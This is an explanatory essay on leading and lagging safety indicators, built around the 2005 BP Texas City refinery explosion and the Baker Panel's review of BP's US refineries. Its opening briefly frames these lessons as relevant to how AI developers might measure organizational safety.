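# Leading indicators of organizational safety: the Texas City refinery explosion and what AI developers could measure

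## Personal safety, process safety and the two kinds of indicator

A safety indicator is a measurement used to judge how well an organization controls its dangers. Oil refinery managers can count injuries, leaks, overdue inspections or alarms that fail when tested, and these counts may not agree. The oil and chemical industries began to take the choice among them seriously after March 2005, when an explosion killed 15 people at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, a site with a low injury rate.

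Companies that build advanced AI face a related problem. The severe accidents people fear from their systems may be rare or unprecedented, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Safety may have to be judged partly by evidence about the organization itself, such as whether staff finish safety tests and act on the results.

### Falls and explosions

A worker who slips off a ladder and breaks an arm has suffered a failure of personal safety. Process safety fails when, for example, a storage tank overflows and the gasoline vapor catches fire, which may kill many people at once. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009) distinguishes the two by type of hazard. Process hazards come from the processing that the plant exists to do, whereas falls, electrocutions and vehicle accidents happen to individuals and may have little to do with that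 processing.

An accident beside a chemical unit is not necessarily a process safety event. *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, gives the example of a fall from a ladder, which does not count unless escaping chemicals caused it.

The two kinds of accident also have different causes. A fall depends mostly on the conditions of one task, such as the ladder, the footing and what the worker was carrying. For tank overflows, Ian Travers (2016), in *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator!*, describes a typical tank with a level gauge, a high-level alarm, a second alarm above it and an independent switch as the last resort. Gasoline overflows only if every one of these fails or is ignored. That can result from several people's decisions, none as obviously dangerous as standing on a wobbly ladder. Perhaps a technician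 put off calibrating the gauge, a short-staffed night shift had grown used to silencing the alarms, the designers chose a switch that was hard to test, and a manager who knew about the switch postponed replacing it until the next budget.

*Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues, 2019) reviews a 1992 scheme that lists eleven such background conditions, among them poor design, badly managed maintenance, conflicting goals and information that never reaches the people who need it. The paper also describes a disagreement about how visible the trouble is before an accident. The British sociologist Barry Turner argued in 1978 that disasters have an incubation period of months or years, in which poorly understood problems pile up and the organization regards them as normal. If Turner was right, there is something to measure during that period. The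 American sociologist Charles Perrow, by contrast, held that major accidents become inevitable in plants where many processes interact and each step quickly follows the last, and that neither designers nor operators can foresee them.

Since most injuries and deaths at work come from personal hazards, injury statistics mainly reflect how well managers control those hazards. Hopkins gives the example of the Esso gas plant at Longford, Australia, which exploded in 1998. The plant had an impeccable record on injuries that kept people off work, but its managers handled the major hazards poorly. Hopkins remarks that nobody in the airline business would judge flight safety by how many employees miss work through injury.

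Part of the confusion comes from a triangle of workplace accidents that the American engineer Herbert Heinrich first published in 1929, with a few serious injuries at the top and many minor mishaps at the base. Many readers took it to mean that minor accidents are precursors of major ones, so that fewer cut fingers should mean fewer explosions. Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, points out that nobody has shown a proportional relationship between minor and major accidents in process safety. A practical reason to doubt the relationship is that protections against worker injuries often differ from protections against process accidents, as the ISC, the safety center of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, notes. For example, gloves and handrails help prevent cuts and falls but don't stop a corroded pipe from failing.

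### The injury rate

The usual measure of personal safety in the United States is the recordable injury rate. An injury is recordable, roughly, if it needs more than first aid. The BLS, the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives a formula that also covers work-related illnesses:

recordable injury rate = (number of recordable injuries × 200,000) / hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 employees work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the result is close to the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers.

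A hypothetical refinery has 400 full-time employees, who together work 800,000 hours a year and suffer six recordable injuries. Its injury rate is 6 × 200,000 / 800,000, or 1.5, which compares well with the average for American private industry, which BLS (2026) put at 2.3 for 2024. One night a tank overflows, and a cloud of gasoline vapor drifts across the site and disperses without igniting. Nobody is hurt, so the rate stays at 1.5. The next morning a clerk trips on the office stairs and breaks a wrist, and the rate rises to 1.75.

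A single injury can also change a small employer's rate a lot. In a workshop of 20 people, who work 40,000 hours a year, one injury produces a rate of 5. OSHA (2016), the federal workplace safety regulator, warns about this and advises employers to compare themselves with firms of similar size that do similar work.

### Barriers, leading indicators and lagging indicators

Safety specialists use the word "barrier" for a protection between a hazard and an accident. Swuste and colleagues note that engineers tend to reserve the word for physical things that stop or slow an accident, such as a valve or a wall, while the British psychologist James Reason also used it for training, procedures and work permits. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, each barrier is a slice of cheese, and a major accident happens when the holes in several slices line up.

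Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), based its advice to chemical plants on Reason's picture. In HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), both kinds of indicator are ways of finding the holes. A leading indicator measures whether the activities and controls that prevent accidents are working, and people collect it through routine checks before any harm occurs. At a refinery, it might be the share of safety-critical alarms that technicians tested on schedule this month. A lagging indicator measures failures or harm that have already happened, such as the number of leaks this month. HSE also counts events that injured no one and spilled nothing as lagging, provided that an important control failed.

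HSE argues for leading indicators largely because it is often a matter of chance whether a failed control causes a small spill or a catastrophe. If managers wait for failures, the first one may be a catastrophe.

Personal safety and process safety each have lagging and leading indicators. For personal safety, the recordable injury rate is a lagging indicator, and whether workplace safety audits happen on time is a leading one. For process safety, leaks are a lagging indicator and alarm tests are a leading one.

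### Hopkins's objection

Hopkins accepts the distinction between personal and process safety but finds the distinction between leading and lagging indicators close to useless. His evidence comes from the two documents that had done most to spread the leading/lagging distinction.

The 2007 report of the Baker Panel, the independent group that reviewed BP's American refineries after the explosion, criticized BP for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins argues that the Panel misdiagnosed the fault. BP had been tracking injuries that kept people off work, and he says the problem was that this number measured personal safety, not that it was a lagging indicator. The Panel's own main recommendation for measurement was also a lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries.

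Hopkins also shows that the Panel uses "lagging indicator" inconsistently. It first applies the term to measures of harm, then extends it to leaks and failed alarms, which may harm nobody. If any failure counts as lagging, a worker's failure to follow a procedure should count too, but hardly anyone classifies it that way.

The other document is HSE's guide. Hopkins finds that it describes three types of indicator but has only two categories for them. The table lists the types and the three ways HSE sorts them.

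| Type of indicator | Example | By HSE's formal definition | By most of HSE's examples | By HSE's contrast of inputs and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safety activity | Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Unclassified | Leading | Leading |
| B. Failures found by checking | Share of alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| C. Failures in use | Number of alarms that fail when needed | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

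Type B deserves the attention because it causes most of the problems. One refinery can test its alarms late and find that they all work, while another tests every alarm on time and finds that a third don't. A manager who sees only how many tests were done on time will rank the second refinery above the first, even though its alarms are in worse condition. The Baker Panel's examples of routine monitoring were all figures of this kind.

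Hopkins proposes replacing the labels with a test of whether events happen often enough, in the relevant period and place, to yield a meaningful rate. The answer depends on what he calls the level of zoom. A regulator can track deaths across a whole industry, but a single site may go years without one, so its managers must count something more common, such as injuries. Explosions are too rare to count at any single plant, but leaks may not be. *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, Hopkins's later working paper on the Deepwater Horizon blowout, gives a simple example. A rise from one leak to two in a year may be chance, whereas a rise from 100 to 200 almost certainly means that something has got worse.

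Type C is the best evidence when there is enough of it, because each failure in use brings the plant closer to the accident. Managers should fall back on types B and A only when such failures are too few. Hopkins imagines a coal industry with a terrible death toll that responds by auditing safety at each mine more often. If as many miners died the next year, nobody would conclude that safety had improved.

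Hopkins also distrusts type A because managers can improve the figures without improving safety. They can put more people through a training course by shortening it, or close more of the corrections that an audit required by doing each one carelessly, and they can do either in good conscience. Hopkins argues that someone has to lie to improve a failure rate on paper, but that claim is too strong. The size of a gas leak is estimated from pressure, duration and the size of the hole, and Hopkins concedes in the offshore paper that this leaves plenty of room to shade the figure. Staff can also report fewer failures.

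### The replies, and the trouble with near misses

*Safety Science* published Hopkins's paper in 2009 with replies from academics and practitioners. Fifteen years later, Mazri reviewed the exchange and sorted the respondents into two camps. Kjellén, Dyreborg and Hudson wanted to keep the terms but disagreed about their meaning. Woods thought the argument over categories distracted from more urgent subjects, as did Wreathall, whose reply was titled "Leading? Lagging? Whatever!" Zwetsloot proposed one such subject, whether indicators help an organization learn.

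According to Mazri, Hopkins replied that the defenders held two incompatible ideas of leading and lagging. Some define the terms relative to a particular barrier, as HSE's guide does. Others choose one event, usually the leak, and call everything before it leading and everything after it lagging. Neither group applied its own rule consistently. Mazri traces the confusion to the terms' origin in economics, where a leading indicator turns before the economy does and the turn is visible in the data. Safety has no agreed turning point. Mazri concludes that whether a number is leading or lagging depends on how someone uses it. For example, a count of leaks is a lagging indicator for the maintenance crew whose work it reflects, but a leading indicator for a board of directors worried about an explosion.

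In the same exchange, Mearns had asked whether a manager who spends money on leading indicators can ever show that the lagging ones improved as a result. A decade later, Swuste and colleagues answered that nobody had yet demonstrated the connection. This objection is more damaging than the quarrel over words. An indicator can be useful even if its label is vague, but if testing alarms on time has no bearing on leaks, the record of on-time tests doesn't measure the risk of a leak.

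The labels cause the most practical confusion when applied to near misses. A near miss is an event that caused little or no harm but could have caused much more, such as a vapor cloud that didn't ignite. Many companies treat near misses as leading indicators because they come before the accident. Travers, who helped write HSE's guide, objects that a near miss is a barrier failure, and therefore lagging, and that the milder label lets managers dismiss it as good luck. In the tank example, Travers would start counting earlier than most, treating the filling system as having failed whenever the level passes its intended mark, even if that doesn't set off an alarm. CCPS allows near-miss measures to be classed as either leading or lagging and admits that the boundary is indistinct.

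However, counting doesn't suit every near miss. Before the Longford explosion, the plant had an episode of abnormally low temperatures, which Hopkins considers a warning that the company should have heeded. Because this was a single event, there was no rate to plot, and an organization that looked only at its charts would miss it.

The terms are still used despite these problems, and most of HSE's examples follow a workable definition. Types A and B are leading because they come from deliberate checks, while type C is lagging because it records things that have gone wrong. Hopkins dropped both words in the offshore paper as "somewhat confusing". Travers also thinks the information matters far more than the label, and warns that looking for leading indicators can lead companies to measure obscure things of little value.

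### Safety culture

Late repairs and silenced alarms are easier to count than the safety culture behind them. Safety culture is the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much attention safety gets when it competes with goals such as output or cost. The idea spread in the 1980s, when investigators of the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform used it to explain what they had found.

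Swuste and colleagues distinguish three ways of studying safety culture. Some researchers follow the American psychologist Edgar Schein and look for the assumptions that members of an organization no longer notice they hold, which takes long fieldwork and interviews. Others survey workers about how they see risk and management. These surveys describe what specialists call the safety climate at one point in time. They are easy to repeat but poor at showing how an organization changes. Consultants and companies mostly take a third approach, grading cultures from bad to good based on experience. Schein's followers reject this grading because they think a culture is neither good nor bad.

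Researchers disagree about whether safety culture and climate predict accidents. Swuste and colleagues find no conclusive evidence linking a company's culture to its level of safety. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, 2010) cites several studies that link safety climate to safe behavior and to accidents at work. Both may be right, because most accidents at work are falls, cuts and collisions. A questionnaire could predict those quite well and still predict poorly whether a tank will overflow.

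## Texas City, 2002 to 2005: what BP measured and what its records showed

When a tower overflowed at BP's Texas City refinery on March 23, 2005, the refinery had a very low injury rate. BP also had several years of figures on leaks and unfinished repairs there, and a safety culture survey that was two months old. Most of what outsiders know about these figures comes from *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. CSB staff held 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, including BP's e-mails, audits and bonus rules.

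The refinery was BP's largest and the third-largest in the United States. BP acquired it in 1999 by merging with Amoco, an American oil company. About 1,800 BP employees worked there, and in March 2005 about 800 contractors were also on site to overhaul equipment.

### How the tower filled

The tower was part of a unit that made high-octane components for gasoline. It stood 170 feet tall and separated a liquid called raffinate into two parts. The light part left the top as vapor, and the heavy part collected at the bottom and flowed to storage. The startup procedure called for about 6.5 feet of liquid at the bottom.

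Operators relied on instruments near the base to know the liquid level in the tower. A gauge measured the level only within a five-foot span in the bottom nine feet. An alarm tied to the gauge was set for 7.6 feet, and an independent alarm was set for 7.9 feet. A glass window for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for several years. No automatic shutoff would stop the inflow if the level rose too high.

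Operators had shut down this part of the unit for maintenance in February, and they then reported that the gauge was inaccurate. Supervisors postponed the repair until after the startup because the schedule left too little time. On March 22, a supervisor told technicians to stop testing the alarms because the unit was about to start. The supervisor then initialed the checklist to indicate that the tests were complete.

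The night crew began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. The first alarm sounded, but nobody noticed that the independent one didn't. The crew stopped when the gauge showed 99% of its range, or about 9 feet, but the tower held 13 feet. Crews routinely filled the tower this far above the level in the procedure because the liquid often dropped sharply during startup, and losing it could damage the furnace that heated it.

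The day shift's control board operator learned little about what the night crew had done. The man who had filled the tower left early, and the logbook contained one vague line. Some of the storage tanks were nearly full. After a hurried exchange by phone and radio, the board operator believed he shouldn't send heavy raffinate to storage, so he kept the outlet valve closed. At 9:51 a.m. the crew resumed pumping raffinate into the tower, at about 20,000 barrels a day. A faulty meter showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving, when probably none was. The inflow appeared on a different screen, so the operator never saw the two figures side by side.

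The CSB later calculated how much liquid was in the tower as the morning went on.

| Time | Level shown by the gauge | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The reading fell while the level rose because the gauge measured the upward force of the liquid on a float. Once the float was submerged, extra liquid above it did not change that force, but the furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense, which reduced the force. Nobody had calibrated the gauge for this liquid at these temperatures. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked normal.

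The only supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and no one with experience of the unit took over, although BP's rules required someone with that experience during startups. The operator was also running two other units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

### The stack and the trailers

By 12:41 p.m. the rising liquid had compressed the gas above it and raised the pressure. The crew thought the bottom of the tower had overheated, so they vented some gas and turned down the furnace. The operator had also begun to worry that nothing was leaving the tower, and he opened the outlet valve in steps. Liquid began to flow out at 12:59 p.m. The hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger on its way out and warmed the incoming raffinate, which briefly made matters worse because the contents of the tower expanded further.

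At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down the outside to three relief valves 148 feet below. The weight of the liquid in the pipe raised the pressure at the valves from about 21 to about 64 pounds per square inch, above the 40 to 42 at which they were set to open. In six minutes the valves released about 51,900 gallons toward a drum and attached stack that could together hold 22,800. The drum's high-level alarm also failed. Part of the liquid drained into a sewer, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack, fell to the ground and evaporated into a flammable cloud. The cloud exploded at 1:20 p.m., most likely ignited by a diesel pickup truck idling 25 feet from the drum.

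The stack dated from the 1950s and vented directly to the air. Most refineries' disposal systems end in a flare, which burns off escaping vapor after a drum has caught the liquid. Amoco's safety standard, which BP kept, required the refinery to phase out stacks of this kind. In 1992 OSHA cited a similar stack at the refinery as unsafe, but it withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 1997 Amoco replaced this unit's drum and stack with equipment of the same design. In 2002 engineers designing a flare line for a neighboring unit asked whether to make it big enough to serve this unit as well. The refinery manager chose a smaller line to save $150,000.

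All 15 people who died were contractors in or near office trailers. The closest trailer was 121 feet from the drum. Another 180 people were injured. The contractors in the trailers had no part in the startup. BP had put the trailers there because the spot was convenient for work on another unit.

BP had rules that might have kept nonessential people away from the unit. A trailer within 350 feet of a process unit needed a hazard analysis. The team reviewing the first trailer correctly noted that it was too close, but none knew how to do the analysis, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Nine more trailers arrived with no review at all. BP also required a safety review before startups, in which someone had to confirm that nonessential people had left the area. The coordinator responsible for it didn't know the requirement applied to this unit, and nobody did the review.

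### What BP watched and rewarded

In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the chief executive of BP's refining and marketing business that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". According to the CSB, the rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average.

Three workers died at the site that year. One fell inside a tower in May, and in September hot water and steam fatally burned two others who were opening a pipe. BP's injury rate included deaths, which OSHA's version leaves out, but counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. For 1,800 full-time workers, three deaths would add only about 0.17 to the rate.

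The injury rate also affected pay. Under the refinery's bonus plan, cost counted for half of the total and safety for a tenth. In 2003 and 2004 the safety part depended on the injury rate alone. Managers had separate performance contracts, in which health, safety and environmental measures usually made up less than 20%. These measures covered deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents but not process safety. The site's bonuses for 2004 went up despite the three deaths.

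BP also gave cost more weight than safety when it set budgets. In 1999 its chief executive ordered BP's businesses to cut cash costs by at least 25%. The head of one refinery considered the target unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to meeting it. Texas City cut spending on training, inspection and maintenance, and merged two control board jobs into one. In late 2004 BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut in the next year's budget. The plant manager objected and won back less than half of the money.

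In 2004 the site expanded a program in which employees watched one another work and pointed out hazards, and they recorded 48,000 observations that year. But the observations rarely covered equipment, management decisions or other aspects of process safety. Someone walking around the plant can spot a worker without a harness much more easily than a badly calibrated gauge.

Like BP, OSHA relied on injury rates, which it used to decide which sites to inspect. Between 1995 and March 2005, its federal inspectors made no planned comprehensive process safety inspections at any oil refinery.

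### What the site's own records showed

Texas City's process safety group kept its own figures. None counted toward bonuses or performance contracts by 2004, and most were getting worse.

The clearest indicator was the number of leaks, which the industry calls losses of primary containment: unplanned or uncontrolled releases of material from the vessel or pipe meant to hold it. Leaks rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. If leaks occur independently and at a constant rate, two yearly counts of this size should usually differ by no more than about 60, so a rise of 208 is very unlikely to be chance. Better reporting could also raise the count, but according to the site's 2005 safety plan, staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences, so the true number may have been higher. An earlier study counted only about 80 hydrocarbon releases for 2000 and 2001 together,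 which suggests that it used a much narrower definition of a leak.

A second set of figures covered action items, which are corrections that an audit, hazard study or investigation has required, each with a person responsible and a due date. The site closed 95% of its process safety action items in 2002, against a target of 90%, but 79% in 2004. The process safety manager pointed out that the rate had fallen since 2003, when BP dropped it from the bonus formula. By the end of 2004, the site had closed only 33% of the action items from incident investigations.

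The timing suggests that people stopped closing items once nobody paid them to. It also raises a question about the earlier 95%, since Hopkins worries that people can close an item without fixing anything. This happened at least once at Texas City. In 2001 a review called for either a training simulator or regular drills in which crews would talk through emergencies. BP recorded the item as resolved in April 2003, with a drill program in place, but the site's own training audits in 2003 and 2004 found no such program. The same audits found that a quarter of the unit's operators received yearly appraisals, while the performance record of the person responsible for the appraisals showed 100%.

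Equipment was also breaking down more. Mechanical availability is the share of time that equipment is fit to run, after subtracting maintenance. An industry comparison for 2004 ranked Texas City 79th of 82 American refineries on this measure. Availability is mainly a business statistic, and a refinery can lose running time for reasons that have little to do with danger. But some of Texas City's lost time came from accidents. In March 2004 a thinning furnace pipe burst and caused a fire that cost $30 million. The year before, an inspector had recommended checking the pipe. Workers had found the thinning during maintenance but did not repair it.

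The records most relevant to the explosion were in the unit's control system, which stored data from 19 startups over five years, including the one that ended in the explosion. In 15 of them, liquid in the tower rose above the range of the gauge, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. BP had installed software to record when equipment went outside its safe limits, but nobody had switched on the function that reported this to managers, and nobody had set an upper limit for the liquid in the tower. Engineers and supervisors told the CSB that they didn't know what had happened in the earlier startups.

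Eight serious releases from the stack between 1994 and 2004 were also warning signs. Six formed vapor clouds at or near the ground, and two caught fire. Amoco and BP investigated at most three of them. Eight events in a decade are too few to give a useful rate, so someone would have had to study each one to learn from them. In the 1994 case, another tower in the unit had overfilled while a faulty gauge gave operators a false reading, much as happened in 2005.

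The leaks and overdue repairs were good evidence that Texas City was getting more dangerous, but none of the site-wide figures identified this tower as a hazard. Managers who took the evidence seriously would still have had to find out where the danger was, and BP's 2003 ranking of the refinery's 80 worst accident risks included nothing in this unit.

### Asking the workforce

In late 2004 the plant manager, Don Parus, hired a consulting firm, the Telos Group, to survey the site's safety culture. The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 people and reported in January 2005.

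The consultants found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Employees blamed accidents mainly on production pressure, lack of time and too few staff. Many thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. The consultants' explanation was that injuries counted for or against a manager immediately, while the damage from a postponed repair might come years later, under someone else. Texas City had gone through nine plant managers since 1997, so a manager could reasonably expect to be gone by then.

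Workers ranked "making money" as most important to management and "people" as least important, according to *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture* in the trade magazine ISHN.

The survey warrants some caution. Parus ordered it after the fatal accident in September, when people were probably more frightened than usual, and employees at many companies would say that management cares about money. Senior contractors gave more persuasive evidence because they had worked at other plants in the area and could make comparisons that a survey of BP's own staff couldn't provide. They pointed out specific hazards at Texas City that they said those plants didn't have.

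The consultants recorded that workers feared a catastrophe rather than falls, and that the people closest to the equipment feared it most. The workers' fear was a better indicator of this danger than the injury rate.

### Who received the warnings

Many of these findings reached people with the power to act on them. The table traces five warnings from the CSB's account.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What they did |
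|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | A study found overdue inspections and serious concern about a major accident | The site director, who had ordered it, and executives in London | Planned five years of repairs, mostly to pipes, tanks and docks outside the process units |
| September 2003 | An audit found equipment in poor condition and safety corrections overdue | The site director | Started a program to make workers follow rules, and included repairs in the 2005 budget |
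| March 2004 | An audit review of 35 BP businesses found that they did not understand or address major hazards | The chief executive of refining and marketing | Told business heads to review vehicle safety and the control of hazardous tasks |
| August and September 2004 | The process safety group reported that Texas City accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year | Plant managers, then BP's refining leaders | Added process safety action items to the site's goals in early 2005 |
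| January and February 2005 | The Telos survey found fear of catastrophe and too little money for repairs | Plant managers, then two refining vice presidents | Plant managers accepted the findings and asked for $41 million more in the 2006 budget |

BP's responses to warnings were often sincere, but they tended to address a different problem from the one reported. Auditors reported that managers tolerated rule violations and unrepaired equipment, and managers responded by disciplining workers. The 2002 study found faults in both the process units and the infrastructure around them, but most of the money went to the infrastructure. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, though much of the increase was spent on breakdowns.

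Some information was also lost as reports moved up through BP. Staff in the refining division merged the refineries' safety reports before passing them on. The combined report that reached BP's chief executive for 2004 included praise for the division's progress on safety but left out Texas City's three major accidents and three deaths. BP's board of directors didn't learn of them through these reports either.

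That can't explain the decisions of the refining executives, who had heard a great deal. The vice president for health, safety and environment in refining told the CSB that they had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because the injury rate had improved. This is the strongest evidence that the choice of indicator mattered, because BP's leaders had other figures but based their decision on the one that tracked injuries such as falls and cuts.

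The plant manager seems to have held both views at once. On March 17, 2005, he sent supervisors a summary of the Telos findings, in which he accepted responsibility for the results. He also wrote that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever" and that the refinery had just made a record profit of more than $1 billion.

Two days earlier, the site's safety department had warned in a business plan that the refinery would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Over the previous 30 years, 23 workers had died at the site, or one every 16 months on average, so the department only had to assume that the next year or so would resemble the past. It is remarkable that a department could put this warning in a business plan and the plant could keep running as before.

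### The lesson from Grangemouth

BP already had good reason to distrust injury rates. In 2000, its refinery at Grangemouth, Scotland, had a large fire and two other serious failures in quick succession. That year, BP's chief executive promised in the company magazine that BP would learn from them. Britain's HSE investigated and published its report in 2003, and BP set up its own task force.

Three of BP's senior process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, summarized the lessons of Grangemouth in a 2004 article. They wrote that injury figures such as days away from work are a poor indicator of process safety, and that companies should develop separate indicators for major hazards. They also described how Grangemouth had quietly sacrificed safety for short-term savings until staff stopped questioning it.

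So at least one person at Texas City had published an explanation of what was wrong with the site's main safety measure a year before the explosion. The CSB found that many other managers, including senior executives, knew little about Grangemouth. BP had circulated the lessons to its refineries but left each one to decide what to do with them. Texas City's process safety group kept indicators of the kind the article recommended, but they had little influence because they weren't part of anyone's bonus or performance contract.

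### Two explanations of the explosion

BP's May 2005 interim report on the explosion named four critical factors without which the accident would not have happened, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006). BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report, Isomerization Unit Explosion Final Report, Texas City, Texas* (2005), published on December 9, added underlying causes in the company's systems. But BP continued to emphasize the crew's role. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports that one of the critical factors was staff's failure to follow procedures, which BP said had led to the overfilling and made the consequences much worse.

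In its statement on the final report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed the explosion on "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation".

The two accounts agree on more than this suggests. The CSB accepted that mistakes by the operators and supervisors were immediate causes, and BP was right that the tower would not have overflowed if the crew had followed the startup procedure. The outlet valve should have been open. Earlier crews had also let the level run too high, but only this crew filled the whole tower.

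The trouble with BP's emphasis is that nearly every crew at Texas City departed from the startup procedure, so firing or retraining the last one wouldn't change much. Crews kept both the liquid level within the gauge's range and the pressure within its alarm limit in only one of the 19 startups. The procedure was out of date and didn't address the sharp swings in level that could wreck the furnace, so operators had worked out their own method and taught it to newcomers. Managers still certified the procedure as current every year.

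The CSB's explanation is convincing because it traces particular decisions to particular failures on the day. The maintenance schedule left no time to repair the gauge, and a decision to save money on pipe left the stack without a flare. Cost cuts had also reduced the training department from 28 people to eight, and the operators never practiced handling an overfilled tower on a simulator. The explanation would be weak without these links, because many large companies cut budgets and reorganize, and most of their plants don't explode. Blaming the culture of a whole corporation can also be too easy, since almost any fault will fit.

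Later events also fit the CSB's account better. In July and August 2005, equipment failed in two other units at Texas City, and the first failure caused a major fire. On December 13, four days after BP published its final report, a distillation tower overfilled during startup at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana. The outlet valve was closed, and a newly installed level gauge had failed.

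## The Baker Panel's review of BP's five US refineries

On August 17, 2005, less than five months after the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) urged BP's board of directors to commission an independent panel on how the company managed safety at its refineries. It was the CSB's first urgent recommendation, a step the agency takes before finishing an investigation only when it believes a hazard could soon cause serious harm. The CSB's *Urgent Recommendation* (2005) cites, among other reasons, two further accidents at Texas City that summer and HSE's findings at Grangemouth. The CSB asked for an outside chair, employee representatives, experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, full access to records and staff, and a public report.

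BP agreed, and in October it announced an 11-member panel chaired by James A. Baker III, a former U.S. secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, included Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies the safety of complex systems; Glenn Erwin, who monitored refinery safety for the United Steelworkers union; and Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the U.S. Navy's nuclear reactor program.

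BP paid for the review and could comment on the report's factual accuracy before publication. The Panel had no power to compel testimony or documents. BP withheld papers its lawyers considered privileged, a few it called sensitive, and most individual performance contracts, and nobody searched the company's e-mail systematically. The report was so unflattering to BP that the company's funding is unlikely to have made the Panel lenient. The missing documents were a bigger weakness, especially when the Panel tried to find out why some refineries had been short of money.

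The Panel's charter barred it from assigning blame or duplicating the CSB's search for the explosion's root causes. Bowman (2007), in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. “Skip” Bowman*, told a congressional committee that the members wanted to understand BP's values, beliefs and assumptions at its five US refineries: Texas City; Carson, California; Cherry Point, Washington; Toledo, Ohio; and Whiting, Indiana. Leaving out blame probably made employees more willing to talk. But it also meant that the Panel, unlike the CSB, did not show which of the weaknesses it described had contributed to the explosion.

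### How the Panel examined the refineries

Panel members toured each refinery and held a public meeting nearby. They and their staff interviewed more than 700 people, about half of them hourly workers and contractors. No lawyer or company representative sat in on the workers' interviews, but a BP lawyer attended the interviews with senior refinery managers. The Panel and its staff also reviewed more than 340,000 pages of documents.

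Outside consultants checked whether the refineries followed their safety procedures or merely had what the Panel called "paper systems". Teams of five or six people spent two weeks at each refinery except Texas City, sampling equipment and records. Once they found a weakness in one area, they moved on to the next, so their results show that problems existed but not how common they were. At Texas City, the Panel relied, at BP's request, on an audit that BP had already promised OSHA in a settlement, and the Panel's consultants could observe that audit and add to it.

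The consultants found one hazard that they considered imminent. On a tower at Whiting, relief valves sat above rupture disks, thin membranes that burst when the pressure below them gets too high. A disk responds to the difference in pressure between its two sides, so pressure trapped above it can stop it from bursting when it should. Operators had recorded too much pressure at seven of the tower's eight disks in every quarterly log for the previous two years, but nobody had acted on the readings. BP corrected the problem quickly after the consultants pointed it out.

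### The workforce survey

The Panel found no suitable questionnaire on process safety culture, so it wrote one. In May 2006, it invited employees and contractors at all five refineries to respond anonymously to 65 statements. They could agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, disagree or mark that they had no opinion. The statements covered reporting, management's commitment to safety, supervisors, procedures and equipment, training, and workers' power to act on their concerns. Of 10,298 people, 7,451 (72%) took part. The response rate ranged from 65% at Whiting to 76% at Texas City.

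The table shows the percentage of people who gave the unfavorable answer to four of the statements. The first figure in each pair is for operators, who run the equipment, and the second is for operations managers.

| Statement, paraphrased | Cherry Point | Carson | Whiting | Texas City | Toledo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' actions show that process safety is a high priority | 12 / 5 | 17 / 0 | 16 / 4 | 29 / 6 | 54 / 12 |
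| Operational pressure doesn't lead people to cut corners on process safety | 11 / 5 | 19 / 15 | 28 / 7 | 35 / 16 | 49 / 14 |
| After an incident, managers care more about fixing hazards than assigning blame | 7 / 0 | 16 / 5 | 25 / 7 | 46 / 17 | 50 / 5 |
| I can challenge refinery management on process safety without fear | 14 / 10 | 21 / 8 | 16 / 5 | 43 / 22 | 52 / 24 |

Operators gave more unfavorable answers than managers in every case. Managers at Toledo and Carson gave equally positive answers about blame, but Toledo's operators were three times as likely as Carson's to answer unfavorably. A survey of only the managers would have missed this difference between the refineries. Senior managers might have been more guarded in their interviews because lawyers were present, but that can't explain the gap in an anonymous survey.

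Managers were sometimes more pessimistic than operators. At Texas City, 61% of maintenance managers agreed that workers sometimes worked around process safety concerns instead of reporting them, compared with 50% of operators. Safety staff were often the most worried about funding. Nearly half (49%) of the refinery's full-time health, safety, security and environmental staff thought process safety programs lacked adequate funding, compared with 25% of operators.

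The Panel thought a survey statement deserved more attention when about 20% of answers were unfavorable, and particular attention above 25%. It set a stricter standard than is usual in workplace surveys because process accidents can be catastrophic. The Panel relied on judgment to set these thresholds because the questionnaire was new and had no results from other companies or earlier years for comparison.

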